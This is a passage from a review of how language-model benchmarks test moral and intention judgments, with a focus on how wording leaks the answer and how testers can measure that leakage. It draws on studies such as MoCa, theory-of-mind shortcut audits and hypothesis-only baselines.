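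Their comprehension checks bear more directly on intent cues. In the second experiment, nobody who read that Grace had poisoned her friend by accident said that she had meant to, so the death did not override her stated innocent belief. Of those who read that she thought the powder was poison and her friend was fine, 26% got her intention wrong. Davenport and Coley suspect that this version of the coffee story was confusing. The happy ending may also have made readers doubt that she meant any harm, but nobody made the same mistake about the jellyfish story.

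Stating a character's belief thus seems to largely prevent readers from reading malice into a bad outcome. In a story that reports only behaviour, the outcome itself becomes a cue to intent. If every deliberate act in a test ends in harm and every accident ends well, a model can score perfectly on intention just by checking whether anybody got hurt. The same model would be right about only two of Grace's four versions, those in which belief and outcome match, which is no better than guessing.

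## Do models judge differently when an intention is stated and when it must be inferred?

A hunter fires at a bird and hits his partner. People generally forgive him, as Young and Saxe (2011) point out, but they would want him punished if he had been aiming at his partner. Judging him takes two abilities: finding the intention (working out from the evidence what he was trying to do) and weighing it (giving it the right influence on the verdict). Courts often divide these tasks between a jury, which decides whether the defendant meant to kill, and a judge, who accepts that finding and sets the sentence.

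If a vignette states that the hunter meant to hit the bird, the reader has no intention to infer, and a lenient verdict shows only that the reader makes allowance for innocent intentions. A model that could never tell a stray shot from an aimed one could still get full marks. If the vignette leaves the intention out, a harsh verdict is ambiguous, as it would be in Grace's story without her belief, because the model may have misread the intention or given it no weight. The tester therefore also has to ask what the hunter was trying to do.

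### Stories borrowed from psychology

The first tests reused vignettes from experiments with people. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) reports how GPT-3.5 judged Knobe's chairman, who knowingly harms or helps the environment for profit. The model gave him "a lot of blame" in all 520 runs of the harmful version and "a lot of praise" in 516 of 520 runs of the helpful version. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 on eight studies and found that how closely the models matched people varied by experiment.

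For *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took 144 stories about causes from 20 papers and 62 moral dilemmas from four, and collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each. Two experts labeled the features of each story that were supposed to drive people's answers. In the stories about causes, one feature was whether the agent knew they were breaking a rule or doing something unusual. In the dilemmas, the features included whether the harm was a means to a good end or only a side effect.

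Many of the stories give such features away. In one, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child, and Suzy is already on it. "Billy is not allowed to get on, but he climbs on anyway", and the horse breaks. The rule is in the text, and "anyway" suggests that Billy knew about it. The question is whether Billy caused the damage. The questions in *MoCa* ask only whether somebody caused an outcome or whether an action was permissible, not what anybody intended.

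Nie and colleagues sorted the answers into yes, no and ambiguous, where ambiguous meant that between 40% and 60% of people said yes. GPT-4 came closest to people, but matched them on only 43.1% of the stories about causes and 41.9% of the dilemmas. Calling every dilemma ambiguous would have matched people on 29 of the 62, or 47%.

A smaller result bears more directly on how models find relevant features and weigh them. The researchers showed an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, a few examples and asked it to label the features in each story. It was right 85.5% of the time for causes and 70.9% for dilemmas, where guessing would give about 50% because most features have two possible values. Yet its own verdicts matched people's on only 37.8% and 32.3% of the stories, respectively. It could identify many of the facts that influence people's verdicts, even though they didn't influence its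 own in the same way. Finding a feature was fairly easy here, though, because the stories often stated it.

### Dilemmas built from a template

Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, had GPT-4 fill in a template to produce 50 scenarios with eight versions each. The versions varied whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it was avoidable, and whether the agent acted or failed to act. In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a park. The means versions use the phrase "As a means to improve some of the park's facilities", then state that the renovation requires closing a much-loved space for a while. The side-effect versions use the phrase "as a side effect" instead.

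A hundred people rated 80 of these items, and so did GPT-4 and Claude-2. Unlike *MoCa*, this test had separate questions on whether the action was permissible and whether the agent intended the harm. People and both models rated the harm as more intended and the action as less permissible when the harm was a means to an end or was avoidable. The models' ratings correlated with people's on both questions, but less closely on intention, where the models often gave a neutral answer or the lowest rating.

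The text never says that Noor wants to deprive anyone of the park. But the phrase "as a means to" labels the harm as a means, and people normally intend the means they use, so a reader can easily infer the intention. There is some reason to suspect that GPT-4 relied on the phrase. It could not reliably keep the means and side-effect versions distinct when it wrote them together, so Fränken and colleagues had to request them separately. Yet it distinguished the finished items when it rated them. This is only weak evidence, because writing and rating are different tasks. Testing GPT-4 on a version without the phrase could check whether it relied on it.

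People's intention ratings may partly reflect judgments about blame. Making the harm avoidable raised the ratings by 0.33, while making it a means raised them by only 0.19. Yet whether the harm was avoidable, because the city would not otherwise have closed the park, has no bearing on what Noor is trying to do.

### A bias that appears with fine-tuning

People call a harmful side effect intentional more readily than a helpful one. This "side-effect effect" is another case of a moral evaluation affecting an answer about intention. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for it in three openly available models, before and after the fine-tuning that turns a text-continuation program into an assistant. Half of their 80 scenarios have a harmful side effect and half a helpful one. In one harmful scenario,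 Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline. He "did not care at all" about its effect on babies and "knew his gadget would kill babies". The model rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill caused the deaths intentionally.

The table shows how much higher the average rating was for harmful side effects than for helpful ones.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
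| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

In an earlier study with 22 people and 20 of the same scenarios, the gap was 3.15. The gap for a larger Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters, rose from 0.39 before fine-tuning to 6.07 after, almost twice the human gap.

A language model processes text in layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the previous one. In the fine-tuned models, these numbers differed between harmful and helpful scenarios mainly in the middle and later layers, while before fine-tuning they hardly differed at any layer. Raimondi and colleagues then ran a scenario through the original model, copied its numbers at one layer into the fine-tuned model, and let the fine-tuned model finish. When they used the best layer, the gap almost disappeared, and average scores on four general benchmarks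 fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points.

In the researchers' algorithm, the copied numbers replace everything the fine-tuned model has computed up to the layer where they are inserted. The patched model is in effect the lower part of the original model joined to the upper part of the fine-tuned one. The result therefore shows that the bias depends on what the fine-tuned model does up to that layer. It does not show that the bias sits in a single layer, so the researchers' description of the bias as localised is more precise than the intervention supports.

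The experiment can't test whether models infer intentions, because every scenario states what the agent knew and that he didn't care. Only the value of the side effect changes. The experiment also can't show whether the patched models still distinguish accidents from intended harm, because the scenarios include neither.

### Scenarios that don't point out what matters

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, object to ready-made scenarios in general. They argue that the writer has already done much of the moral reasoning by deciding what to mention. An author leaves out details such as the weather and the furniture, keeps only those of obvious moral importance, describes them with verbs such as "steal" or "lie", and ends with a question that makes the dilemma explicit. Readers then assume, by Grice's principle, that whatever remains is relevant. Kilov and colleagues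 call this pre-highlighting, and several of its techniques also leak an intention.

Their first experiment used 12 published vignettes, three from each of four sources, including an earlier version of the template-built dilemmas. Some vignettes state what the characters want, as in "Joan wants to have a fun night." Six models and 22 members of the public did the same five tasks. They listed up to five morally relevant features, divided 100 points of importance among them, gave reasons, recommended an action, and identified what further information would be useful. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one for each task.

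For the second experiment, the researchers chose 12 scenarios from an unpublished collection. They removed morally loaded language and included irrelevant details. In one scenario, Ethan visits a home that wants to adopt a rescue cat. The text mentions recent rain, a passing train and Ethan's build, along with three thin children in threadbare clothes who try to hug him, but it never mentions neglect. Twelve professional philosophers and another 22 members of the public answered, and 586 new assessors compared the results. Kilov and colleagues published the work in conference proceedings in July 2026.

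The researchers report results as log-odds relative to the public's answers. Converted to percentages, these log-odds show how often an assessor would prefer a model's list of relevant features to the public's, with 50% meaning no preference.

| | Published vignettes | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
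| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Philosophers | Not tested | No significant difference |

On the published vignettes, no model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks. On the new scenarios, three models did worse than the public at identifying what mattered, and Claude and Gemini also did worse at judging how much it mattered. No model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better than the public at saying what further information would help. The philosophers did no better than the public on any task.

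Kilov and colleagues conclude that existing tests may substantially overestimate the moral reasoning of models. We would expect the reversal if they are right, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. The models may have been trained on the published vignettes but could not have been trained on the new ones. The stories, respondents and assessors also differed. Most of the first group of assessors lived in North America, and most of the second lived in Britain.

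The comparison with the public is also uneven, because for each vignette the researchers picked the best of several human answers but used each model's first answer. The models succeeded in the first experiment despite this disadvantage, which also makes their failure in the second weaker evidence against them. Scores in the table are relative to the public's answers, so a stronger set of human answers in the second experiment would have lowered every model's score, even if the models had done equally well in both.

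Neither experiment varied an intention, although one of the new scenarios could have. In it, Carlos remembers a shopping trip on which his sister pointed at a pack of gum, said "Look at that," and put it in her pocket. Their mother paid for the other groceries and they left. The word "steal" doesn't appear, and the girl may have meant to take the gum or forgotten about it. The question is whether Carlos should tell their mother. An assessor would probably reward an answer that raised the possibility of an honest mistake, but nobody asked the models whether the girl meant to take the gum.

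### Accidental harm in a chain of command

A newer benchmark, from Yu, Kong and colleagues' *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), has 7,639 questions, with separate ones for responsibility and blame. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike during an exercise and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. Workers are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader picks that one, a soldier carries out the order, and the strike injures the workers. The model has to judge how much responsibility or blame each man deserves.

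Yu and colleagues avoided explicitly labelling the factors they varied, such as intention and foreknowledge. But the story says that the general was "unaware" of the workers and that the other two men knew about them. The reader has to make a judgement from a stated belief, as in the Belgian story of Steve and the overloaded shelf. In this benchmark, intention concerns the action rather than its result. All three men intend the strike, which leaves open whether any of them intends to hurt the workers.

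The 32 models agreed only partly with human judgements, and larger models agreed more. Two psychology experts made those judgements, and Yu and colleagues kept only the questions on which both experts agreed. This makes the answer key more reliable but removes the cases on which reasonable people differ. Every story also ends badly, so the benchmark covers accidental harm but not failed attempts to cause harm.

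### One whistleblower, with his motive open, hinted at or stated

Two recent studies come closer to comparing a stated intention with an inferred one. Both use a story in which Dr Bauer discovers that his colleague Dr Schmitt is billing an insurer for treatment he never gave. Dr Bauer either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. The text doesn't include his reason for doing so.

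Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared five models with 867 people in two groups. The models ranked Dr Bauer's character across the four versions much as people did. For the group that read the story as a recent event in their own team, the correlations were between 0.90 and 0.95, although each rests on only four averages. But the models explained his conduct differently. On a six-point scale, they rated his wish to help others 1.13 points higher than people did and his wish to harm or humiliate others 1.07 points lower. A test of character judgments alone would have missed this difference, so a human-like verdict is poor evidence that a model attributes the same motives as people do.

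In a follow-up, *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) varied how much the text revealed. Wu and Shi mainly tested Gemma 4 12B, a small open model. They measured each motive on a scale where 0 is the model's average rating for texts that state an opposite motive and 1 is its average for texts that state the motive itself. When a story had Dr Bauer go to the clinic or the authorities but left his motive open, the model's rating of his wish to do harm was almost exactly 0. When the story added that he "wanted to harm Dr Schmitt", the rating rose to between 0.52 and 1.02, depending on whom he told.

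They tested the effect of a hint with a similar story about Stephan, who works for an insurance company and learns that his colleagues have misled customers. When people were asked why Stephan acted as he did, between 8.5% and 16.3% mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. Gemma mentioned this in at most 1% of its answers. When a sentence was added that gave Stephan a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%. It stayed at 7% or less when the added sentence was about moving an armchair and of similar length, so the grudge caused the rise, not the extra text.

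Gemma could evidently infer malice when the story gave a reason for it but didn't state it. But people sometimes suspected malice when the story gave no such reason, and the model almost never did. The characters are fictional and the text doesn't settle their motives, so a model that doesn't suspect Dr Bauer may be less like people without being less accurate. Only the model was given the version with the grudge, so we don't know how many people would have inferred malice from it. Wu and Shi also didn't ask how much blame anyone deserved.

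A model may detect an intention without using it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages in which people share something they made, such as a birdhouse, and want either appreciation or criticism. Some messages state the wish, while others only imply it, for example by mentioning that the birdhouse is a present for the sender's mother or is going into a portfolio. Kwon trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six small open models. It identified all of the stated wishes and 87% to 95% of the implied ones. The implied wishes leaked somewhat, since a classifier given only the words of the message reached 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

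Yet one of the models, Qwen2.5-3B, offered unrequested feedback to 35% of the senders who had made clear that they wanted appreciation, so its replies often didn't reflect the information available to it. A model could likewise register that the hunter was aiming at the bird and still condemn him as if he had aimed at his partner.

### Why researchers state the intention

There are good reasons to state a character's intention. Readers who disagree about what he was doing would otherwise carry that disagreement into their verdicts on him, and whoever writes the answer key would have to choose one reading arbitrarily. Nie and colleagues also value the control that psychologists' vignettes provide. A researcher can change a few words and attribute the change in people's answers to them, which is much harder with stories written by the public. Small changes of wording can also alter moral judgements,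 so Raimondi and colleagues kept to one fixed format to compare their models with people who had rated the same scenarios.

Researchers have collected decades of human data on stories like Grace's, which use the belief-by-outcome design, and rewriting the stories would make those data much less useful. How models weigh a stated intention is also worth testing in its own right, since users often tell an assistant that something was an accident. But most of the human data provide a baseline only for how people weigh a stated intention, not for how they infer an unstated one.

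### The missing comparison

No one appears to have published a test that gives a model the same moral case twice, once with the intention stated and once with it left to be inferred, and asks about both intention and blame each time. The hunter example can illustrate such a test.

| | He is aiming at his partner | He is aiming at the bird |
|---|---|---|
| Intention stated | The barrel followed his partner along the hedge. He fired, and his partner fell. He had meant to hit him. | A pheasant flew up in front of his partner, and the barrel followed it. He fired, and his partner fell. He had meant to hit the bird. |
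| Intention left to be inferred | The barrel followed his partner along the hedge. He fired, and his partner fell. It was a Tuesday afternoon. | A pheasant flew up in front of his partner, and the barrel followed it. He fired, and his partner fell. It was a Tuesday afternoon. |

Only the last sentence changes within each column. The remark about Tuesday keeps the lengths similar, a precaution Wu and Shi took with Dr Bauer. The partner falls in all four cells, so a model can't identify the intention from the outcome. Testing attempted harm as well would need four more cells in which the shot misses.

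People would also have to answer all four versions, to show whether the bottom row is clear enough to have a right answer. Separate groups of people should answer the questions about intention and blame, and the model should answer them in separate conversations, because a question about intention can prompt a model to consider it, much as the reminders in SimpleToM improved its judgements. Neither question can replace the other because, as Kupfer and colleagues note, outcomes influence people's judgements of blame and punishment far more than their other moral judgements.

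The two questions together would show where a model goes wrong. Let *W* be the difference in blame between the deliberate and the accidental shot when the text states the intention. Let *q* be the share of cases in which the model identifies the intention correctly when the text does not, and suppose that *q* is the same for both shots. If the model then treats an inferred intention exactly like a stated one, it gives the appropriate blame in a share *q* of the cases and the opposite blame in the rest. The difference in blame in the bottom row should therefore be

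(2*q* − 1) × *W*

Suppose *W* is 4 points and the model identifies the intention 90% of the time. The expected difference in the bottom row is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points. If the observed difference is close to that, the model's mistakes about the intention explain the whole drop from 4. If it is only 1 point, the model usually identifies the intention but gives it much less weight than when the narrator states it. Giving an inferred intention somewhat less weight would be reasonable, since the inference can be wrong, and the human answers would show how much less weight people give it.

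## How can leakage be measured in an existing test?

Few published tests come in matched versions like the four about the hunter, so testers usually have to measure leakage from the existing items. They can ask people to mark the cues by hand, check how well a model answers from the cues alone, or use a simple program to count which words go with which answers. They can also remove the cues, or rewrite the stories so that the cue and the behaviour point to different answers.

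An invented test, with made-up scores, makes these checks easier to compare. It has 200 short stories in which something ends up on the floor, by accident in 100 and on purpose in the other 100. A model has to classify each story as accidental or deliberate, and guessing gives 50%.

### Marking the cues by hand

Two coders separately mark every phrase in the stories that names or implies a mental state, such as "on purpose" or "slipped". They should not see the answer key, because a coder who knows that the man meant to drop the marker will find hints of it in harmless words. They then resolve any differences between their marks and count how many stories about accidents and how many about deliberate acts contain at least one cue.

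Raw agreement between coders can overstate their reliability, because some of it is due to chance. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, sorted models' written reasoning by strategy, and a second coder reached 93% agreement with the first on 20 examples. The same figure would be weaker evidence of reliability for intent cues, since most phrases in a story contain none. If each coder marks 10% of the phrases, they will agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement of 93% then gives a kappa of (0.93 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

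Software can detect some of the leakage. In *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had a model describe what is visible in an image before interpreting it, and automatically rejected descriptions that used mental-state language. Such a filter is quick and consistent, but one based on a list of mental-state words would miss "doctored" in the story of Mara's coffee and might flag a harmless "sees".

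Marking shows where the cues are. It can't show whether a model needs them, or even whether they are enough to answer the question.

### Answering from part of the item

A partial-input baseline is a model's score when it is given only part of each item. The method became well known in 2018 through work on natural language inference, the task of determining whether a hypothesis must be true, might be true or must be false given a premise. For some of the largest datasets, crowd workers wrote the hypotheses after reading the premises.

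Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on hypotheses without the premises they were meant to be judged against. It still got 67.0% right on the SNLI dataset, where always giving the most common answer would have scored 34.3%. On the two MultiNLI test sets, it got 53.9% and 52.3% right, compared with about 35% for always giving the most common answer.

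The workers' habits explain much of this. Given a description of a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she was selling them "to help provide for her family". Adding a purpose was an easy way to write something that might be true, so purpose clauses became a sign of that answer.

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a neural network on ten datasets, showing it only the hypothesis and not the original sentence. It did better than always guessing the most common answer on six of them, including SNLI, where it scored 69.0%. Another of the six was built from ratings of whether a participant in a sentence was aware of an event and chose to be involved. The network was right about awareness 88.7% of the time and about choice 87.5%, compared with 59.9% and 65.0% for the most common answer. It could do this partly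 by using general knowledge, such as that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues distinguish such knowledge from quirks of a dataset, but either one lets a model answer without the text it should be using.

To apply the method to an intention test, the tester first shows the model only the question and the marked phrases from each story, such as "accidentally dropped". In a separate run, the tester shows only the question and the answer options. The options never change in the invented test, so the model can't score above 50% on that run. The run is useful when the options differ between items, as they did for Nick and the painting.

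Balepur and colleagues gave 12 models the answer options from three general-knowledge tests without the questions, and all 12 scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on a test of school science. In one item the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which also answered the question correctly, the model got it wrong.

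But the models often guessed the question from the options and then answered it. On the science test, a model's guess matched the real question 83% of the time when its answer was right, compared with 9% when its answer was wrong. Balepur and colleagues conclude that a high score on options alone isn't enough to condemn a test or a model. It is still a good reason to examine the items and how the model reached its answers.

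### Shortcuts in theory-of-mind benchmarks

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in eight theory-of-mind benchmarks. They asked a language model to suggest rules that might give the right answer without any reasoning about minds, turned each rule into a small program, and ran it on items the model had not seen. They counted a rule as a shortcut if it beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points.

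They flagged four of the eight tests, namely ExploreToM, FANToM, ToMi and Hi-ToM. Hi-ToM has nested questions about chains of up to four characters. A rule that answers with the object's location when the first of those characters left the scene scored 95%. In FANToM, whenever one of two options was that the text "does not provide" the information, the other was correct.

Some of the rules are weaker evidence of leakage. In ToMi, one rule gives the object's last location if the question contains "really" or "now", and it is always right. But these questions are about where the object is, not anyone's mind, so looking up its last location is the proper way to answer them.

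Zhong and colleagues also report that questions about intentions were much more resistant to shortcuts than questions about beliefs. However, they describe checking surface features such as the length of an option and its overlap with the story. A test that used the words "on purpose" for every deliberate act could pass that check.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced which event in the story settles each answer in Hi-ToM and found a related problem. In 85% of the 120 questions with four characters in the chain, the correct answer is the same as the answer to a shorter question, or is where the object ended up. Stated mental states are part of the cause, because a character who announces what he believes can settle several links of the chain at once. Such statements accounted for 13% of the links that needed no evidence of their own.

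### How much could the cues supply?

Suppose the model in the invented test gets 94% on the full stories, 91% from the cue words alone and 68% after the tester removes the cues. The full score is 44 points above chance and the cue-only score is 41 points above, so the cues alone could account for 41/44, or about 93%, of the performance above chance.

The same scores can be expressed as information. With 100 accidents and 100 deliberate acts, learning the right answer is worth exactly 1 bit, like learning the result of a coin toss. If the model is wrong with probability *e*, and equally often about accidents and deliberate acts, its answers carry

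1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂ (1 − *e*) bits.

For the cue words, *e* is 0.09 and the result is about 0.56 bits out of a possible 1. This is a minimum for the information in the words, since another reader might get more out of them. It also assumes that the model makes mistakes equally often on deliberate acts and accidents. If all its mistakes were on accidents, the figure would be about 0.64.

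| What the model gets | Accuracy | Above chance | Information in its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stories | 94% | 44 points | 0.67 bit |
| Cue words alone | 91% | 41 points | 0.56 bit |
| Stories without the cues | 68% | 18 points | 0.10 bit |

Sometimes either the cues or the behaviour is enough to answer the same item, so 93% is not the share of the performance that the cues caused. By the same arithmetic, the stories without cues could supply 18/44, or 41%, and the two shares add up to more than 100%. A model could score 91% from the cue words alone and still go by the behaviour when it has both.

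Zhong and colleagues use a similar measure. They calculate how much information each surface feature carries about the right answer, as a share of the maximum, and flag a benchmark if the average over the features is at least 0.15. Averaging can hide a serious leak. If one feature out of five scored 0.56 and the others scored 0, the average would be 0.11 and the benchmark would pass.

### Counting words

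A word-count classifier doesn't need a list of cues in advance. The tester trains it on some of the stories and scores it on the rest, keeping both versions of any matched pair on the same side of the split. The classifier that Gururangan and colleagues used counts single words and pairs of neighbouring words, so it can pick up "by mistake" as well as "accidentally". It can't follow a story because it doesn't use word order beyond those pairs.

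The tester can also check words one at a time. For a word *w* and an answer *a*, Poliak and colleagues calculated

*p*(*a* | *w*) = count(*w*, *a*) / count(*w*)

If "slipped" occurs in 20 of the invented stories and 19 of those are accidents, its score for "accident" is 0.95. In SNLI, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a hypothesis that had to be false. A word that occurs only once always scores 1, so Poliak and colleagues listed only words with at least five occurrences.

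Training a classifier on the scenarios' words is the easiest check, and it can find giveaways that no coder would think of, such as a name that the writer happened to use only in accidents. But a high score can come from either a leak or legitimate evidence of intent. "Snatched" may predict accidents because people snatch at things they didn't mean to let go of, and the test should include such behaviour. A low score doesn't show that the test is free of leaks, especially if the test is small. If each accident has a different adverb, the classifier can't learn a pattern from them, but a language model can still use their meanings to identify the accidents.

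Gururangan and colleagues split their data into easy items, which the classifier gets right, and hard items, which it gets wrong, and used the split to re-examine existing systems. The best of the three they tested got 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. They warn against simply deleting the easy items, because if we delete every false hypothesis that contains "no", the word becomes a sign that the hypothesis isn't false. They suggest balancing such words across the answers instead. That would work for "carefully", which can appear in stories about accidents too, but "accidentally" would have to be removed.

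Hypothesis-only models are still used, for training as well as diagnosis. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses one to train another model to depend less on such artifacts.

### Removing the cues

Here the tester replaces each marked phrase with a neutral one and gives the model the whole story again, otherwise unchanged. "He accidentally dropped the marker" and "He threw the marker down on purpose" might both become "The marker left his hand and landed on the floor". Rewording a similar amount of irrelevant text in another copy of the story helps show whether the editing itself lowers the score.

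Simply deleting the adverb is riskier because, by Rosset's argument, a plain "He dropped the marker" may suggest that he did it on purpose. Deletion could then push the model towards the wrong answer in the accident stories and lower its score for a reason unrelated to its ability to infer intentions from behaviour.

In the invented test, the model's score falls from 94% to 68%. To interpret that fall, we need people to answer the reduced stories too, as with Eo and Lim's wordless replies. If people get 92%, the behaviour is clear enough and the model failed to use it, but if they get only 70%, the model did about as well as could be expected.

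Researchers can't safely assume that people would do well on altered stories. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) discuss the well-known story of a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When the bag is transparent, a character can see the popcorn, but many models still answered that she would believe the label. Researchers had assumed that people would not be fooled, until Strachan and others found in 2024 that people also do worse on altered stories of this kind, though not as badly as the models.

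People can rely on shortcuts too. You et al. wrote stories in which every link in a chain of beliefs needs its own evidence, along with control questions that have a simpler route to the answer. At four links, people got 41.7% of the controls right but only 6.7% of the main questions. This was a small pilot with three stories, which participants couldn't reread, so it partly tested memory. GPT-6 Sol's score fell from 92.0% with one link to 32.5% with four. Without the human scores, readers might have mistaken that drop for a weakness peculiar to the model.

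A score that doesn't fall after the tester removes the cues suggests that the machine wasn't relying on leakage, but only if the tester found all of them. The tester can easily look for remaining cues by running the word-count classifier again on the edited stories.

### Setting the cue against the behaviour

Unlike the previous checks, conflict items can show which information a model uses when it has both the cue and the behaviour, because in these items the two lead to different answers. In one, a man holds a marker out over the floor, looks at it, opens his fingers one by one and folds his arms, but the text states that he dropped it accidentally. In another, the marker slides out of his hand as he turns, and he snatches at it and misses, but the text states that he dropped it deliberately.

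The tester counts how often the model's answer matches the adverb in conflict items, where the adverb and the behaviour disagree. If it matches in 88 of 100, the model mostly goes by the wording in such cases. If it matches in only 12, the model gives more weight to the behaviour, even though the adverb would have been enough to answer the original items.

This measures reliance, and neither answer should be marked as a mistake. A narrator's statement is true by stipulation, so a reader who accepts that the man dropped the marker accidentally, and concludes that he has an odd way of letting go of things, is following the ordinary rules of fiction. One solution is to have a witness, rather than the narrator, say that the man dropped it accidentally. Witnesses can be wrong, so the reader then has to choose between two pieces of evidence. People should also answer these items, to show how much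 weight readers normally give to each piece.

Nobody appears to have published a test in which an adverb contradicts the behaviour in this way. The closest work changes a word so that the correct answer also changes. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5 make small edits to stories, such as changing "like" to "dislike", and measured how reliably models changed their answers. If a model answers a share *A* of the original stories correctly and *B* of the edited ones, it must have answered both versions correctly for at least (*A* + *B* − 1)/*A* of the stories it originally got right. If *A* is 90% and *B* is 80%, that minimum is about 78%.

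*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) has similar items. In one task, which asks whether one person is helping or coercing another, swapping the word for the action reverses the answer. A model that used only that word would get every such item right. These items can show that a model responds to the word, but not how it would answer if the rest of the story supported the opposite answer.

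One weakness of conflict items is that they are strange. Hu and colleagues warn that items designed to catch models out tend to add other difficulties. A model may also handle an obvious contradiction differently from an ordinary story. Its behaviour on conflict items is therefore only indirect evidence of how it answered the originals.

### Tracking states in code

A test can be free of cues and still measure something other than the ability to read minds. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, asked how much of the difficulty of three benchmarks comes from tracking who is where and what has moved. In their system, PDDL-Mind, a language model translates each story into a starting situation and a list of simple actions (move, open, close, grab, drop, ask and tell). An ordinary program then rejects impossible actions, such as taking something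 from a closed cupboard, and records the state of the world after each step, including what each character has seen or heard. The language model uses this record to answer the question.

The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on two of the benchmarks. The questions in MMToM-QA are about the beliefs and goals of a person doing things around a home, and those in MuMA-ToM are about several people acting and talking.

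| | MMToM-QA (%) | MuMA-ToM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning from the story | 61.4 | 41.8 |
| With the list of actions | 77.4 | 79.6 |
| With the checked record of states | 88.3 | 88.8 |
| People | 82.5 | 93.5 |

On the third benchmark, FANToM, the full system scored 80.0% and people scored 87.5%. Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on these benchmarks mainly because they lose track of events, not because they reason badly about beliefs. They recommend the procedure to benchmark designers. If a model still fails when it has an accurate record of events, its errors are better evidence that it has trouble reasoning about beliefs or intentions. In 27 of the 40 failures they inspected, the record was correct and the reasoning was wrong. For example, Karen opened a microwave, saw some chips and left them there, and GPT-4o concluded that she had been looking for chips.

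MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM are two of the four benchmarks that Zhong and colleagues had found free of shortcuts, so an audit for shortcuts and an analysis of bookkeeping can lead to quite different conclusions about the same test.

The program does not solve the benchmarks by itself, though. GPT-4o still has to infer a belief or a goal from the record. The record lists what each character saw, which gives some help with beliefs but less with goals. Even so, GPT-4o's accuracy on the goal questions in MMToM-QA rose from 43.5% to 85.7% when it had a tidy record of movements and objects. This suggests that it could often infer a goal from behaviour once the behaviour was set out clearly.

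The method would need changing before it could help with accidents. PDDL-Mind has an action for dropping but none for throwing, so the man who loses hold of his marker and the man who throws it down would probably get the same record.

### What should count as evidence?

Whether a leak matters depends on what the tester wants to claim. Hu and colleagues argue that researchers disagree about theory of mind in language models largely because they mean different things by it. Some ask whether a model gives the same answers as people. Others ask whether it infers mental states from actions using the same kind of computation as people. Hu and colleagues favour the second question and compare it to asking whether a model has learned to multiply, since a system could give the right answers by looking up every product in a table without having learned multiplication.

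A model that relies on the word "accidentally" is like the system with the table. Its answers match people's on the test, which may be all a tester needs to know, but the match is no reason to expect the model to do well on stories without the word. Hu and colleagues also stress the opposite error, in which a model fails for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. It might fail to work out what "transparent" implies or lose track of a long story. They recommend that testers describe such extra demands, add controls for them, and measure how people do.

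One way to look for the computation itself is to check whether a model's answers fit together. Someone who understands how desires lead to actions can reason in both directions, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

*P*(desire | action) ∝ *P*(action | desire) × *P*(desire)

Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested this on GPT-4o. In their stories, John stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about fifty steps away, and each contains apples, oranges or both. The researchers asked the model where John would go for every combination of beliefs and desires, then used the rule to work out what it should infer from his choice. The model's inferences did not correlate positively with those predictions. In an equivalent set of stories about films, the correlation was 0.57 for desires and 0.03 for beliefs.

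The 0.57 is hard to reconcile with "no coherence". The model version tested is also from May 2024, and the prompts give most of the mental states outright, as in "John believes that the closed box has apples". Even so, the approach is useful to anyone worried about leakage, because the test has no answer key that a model could match to pass.

### When using the words is right

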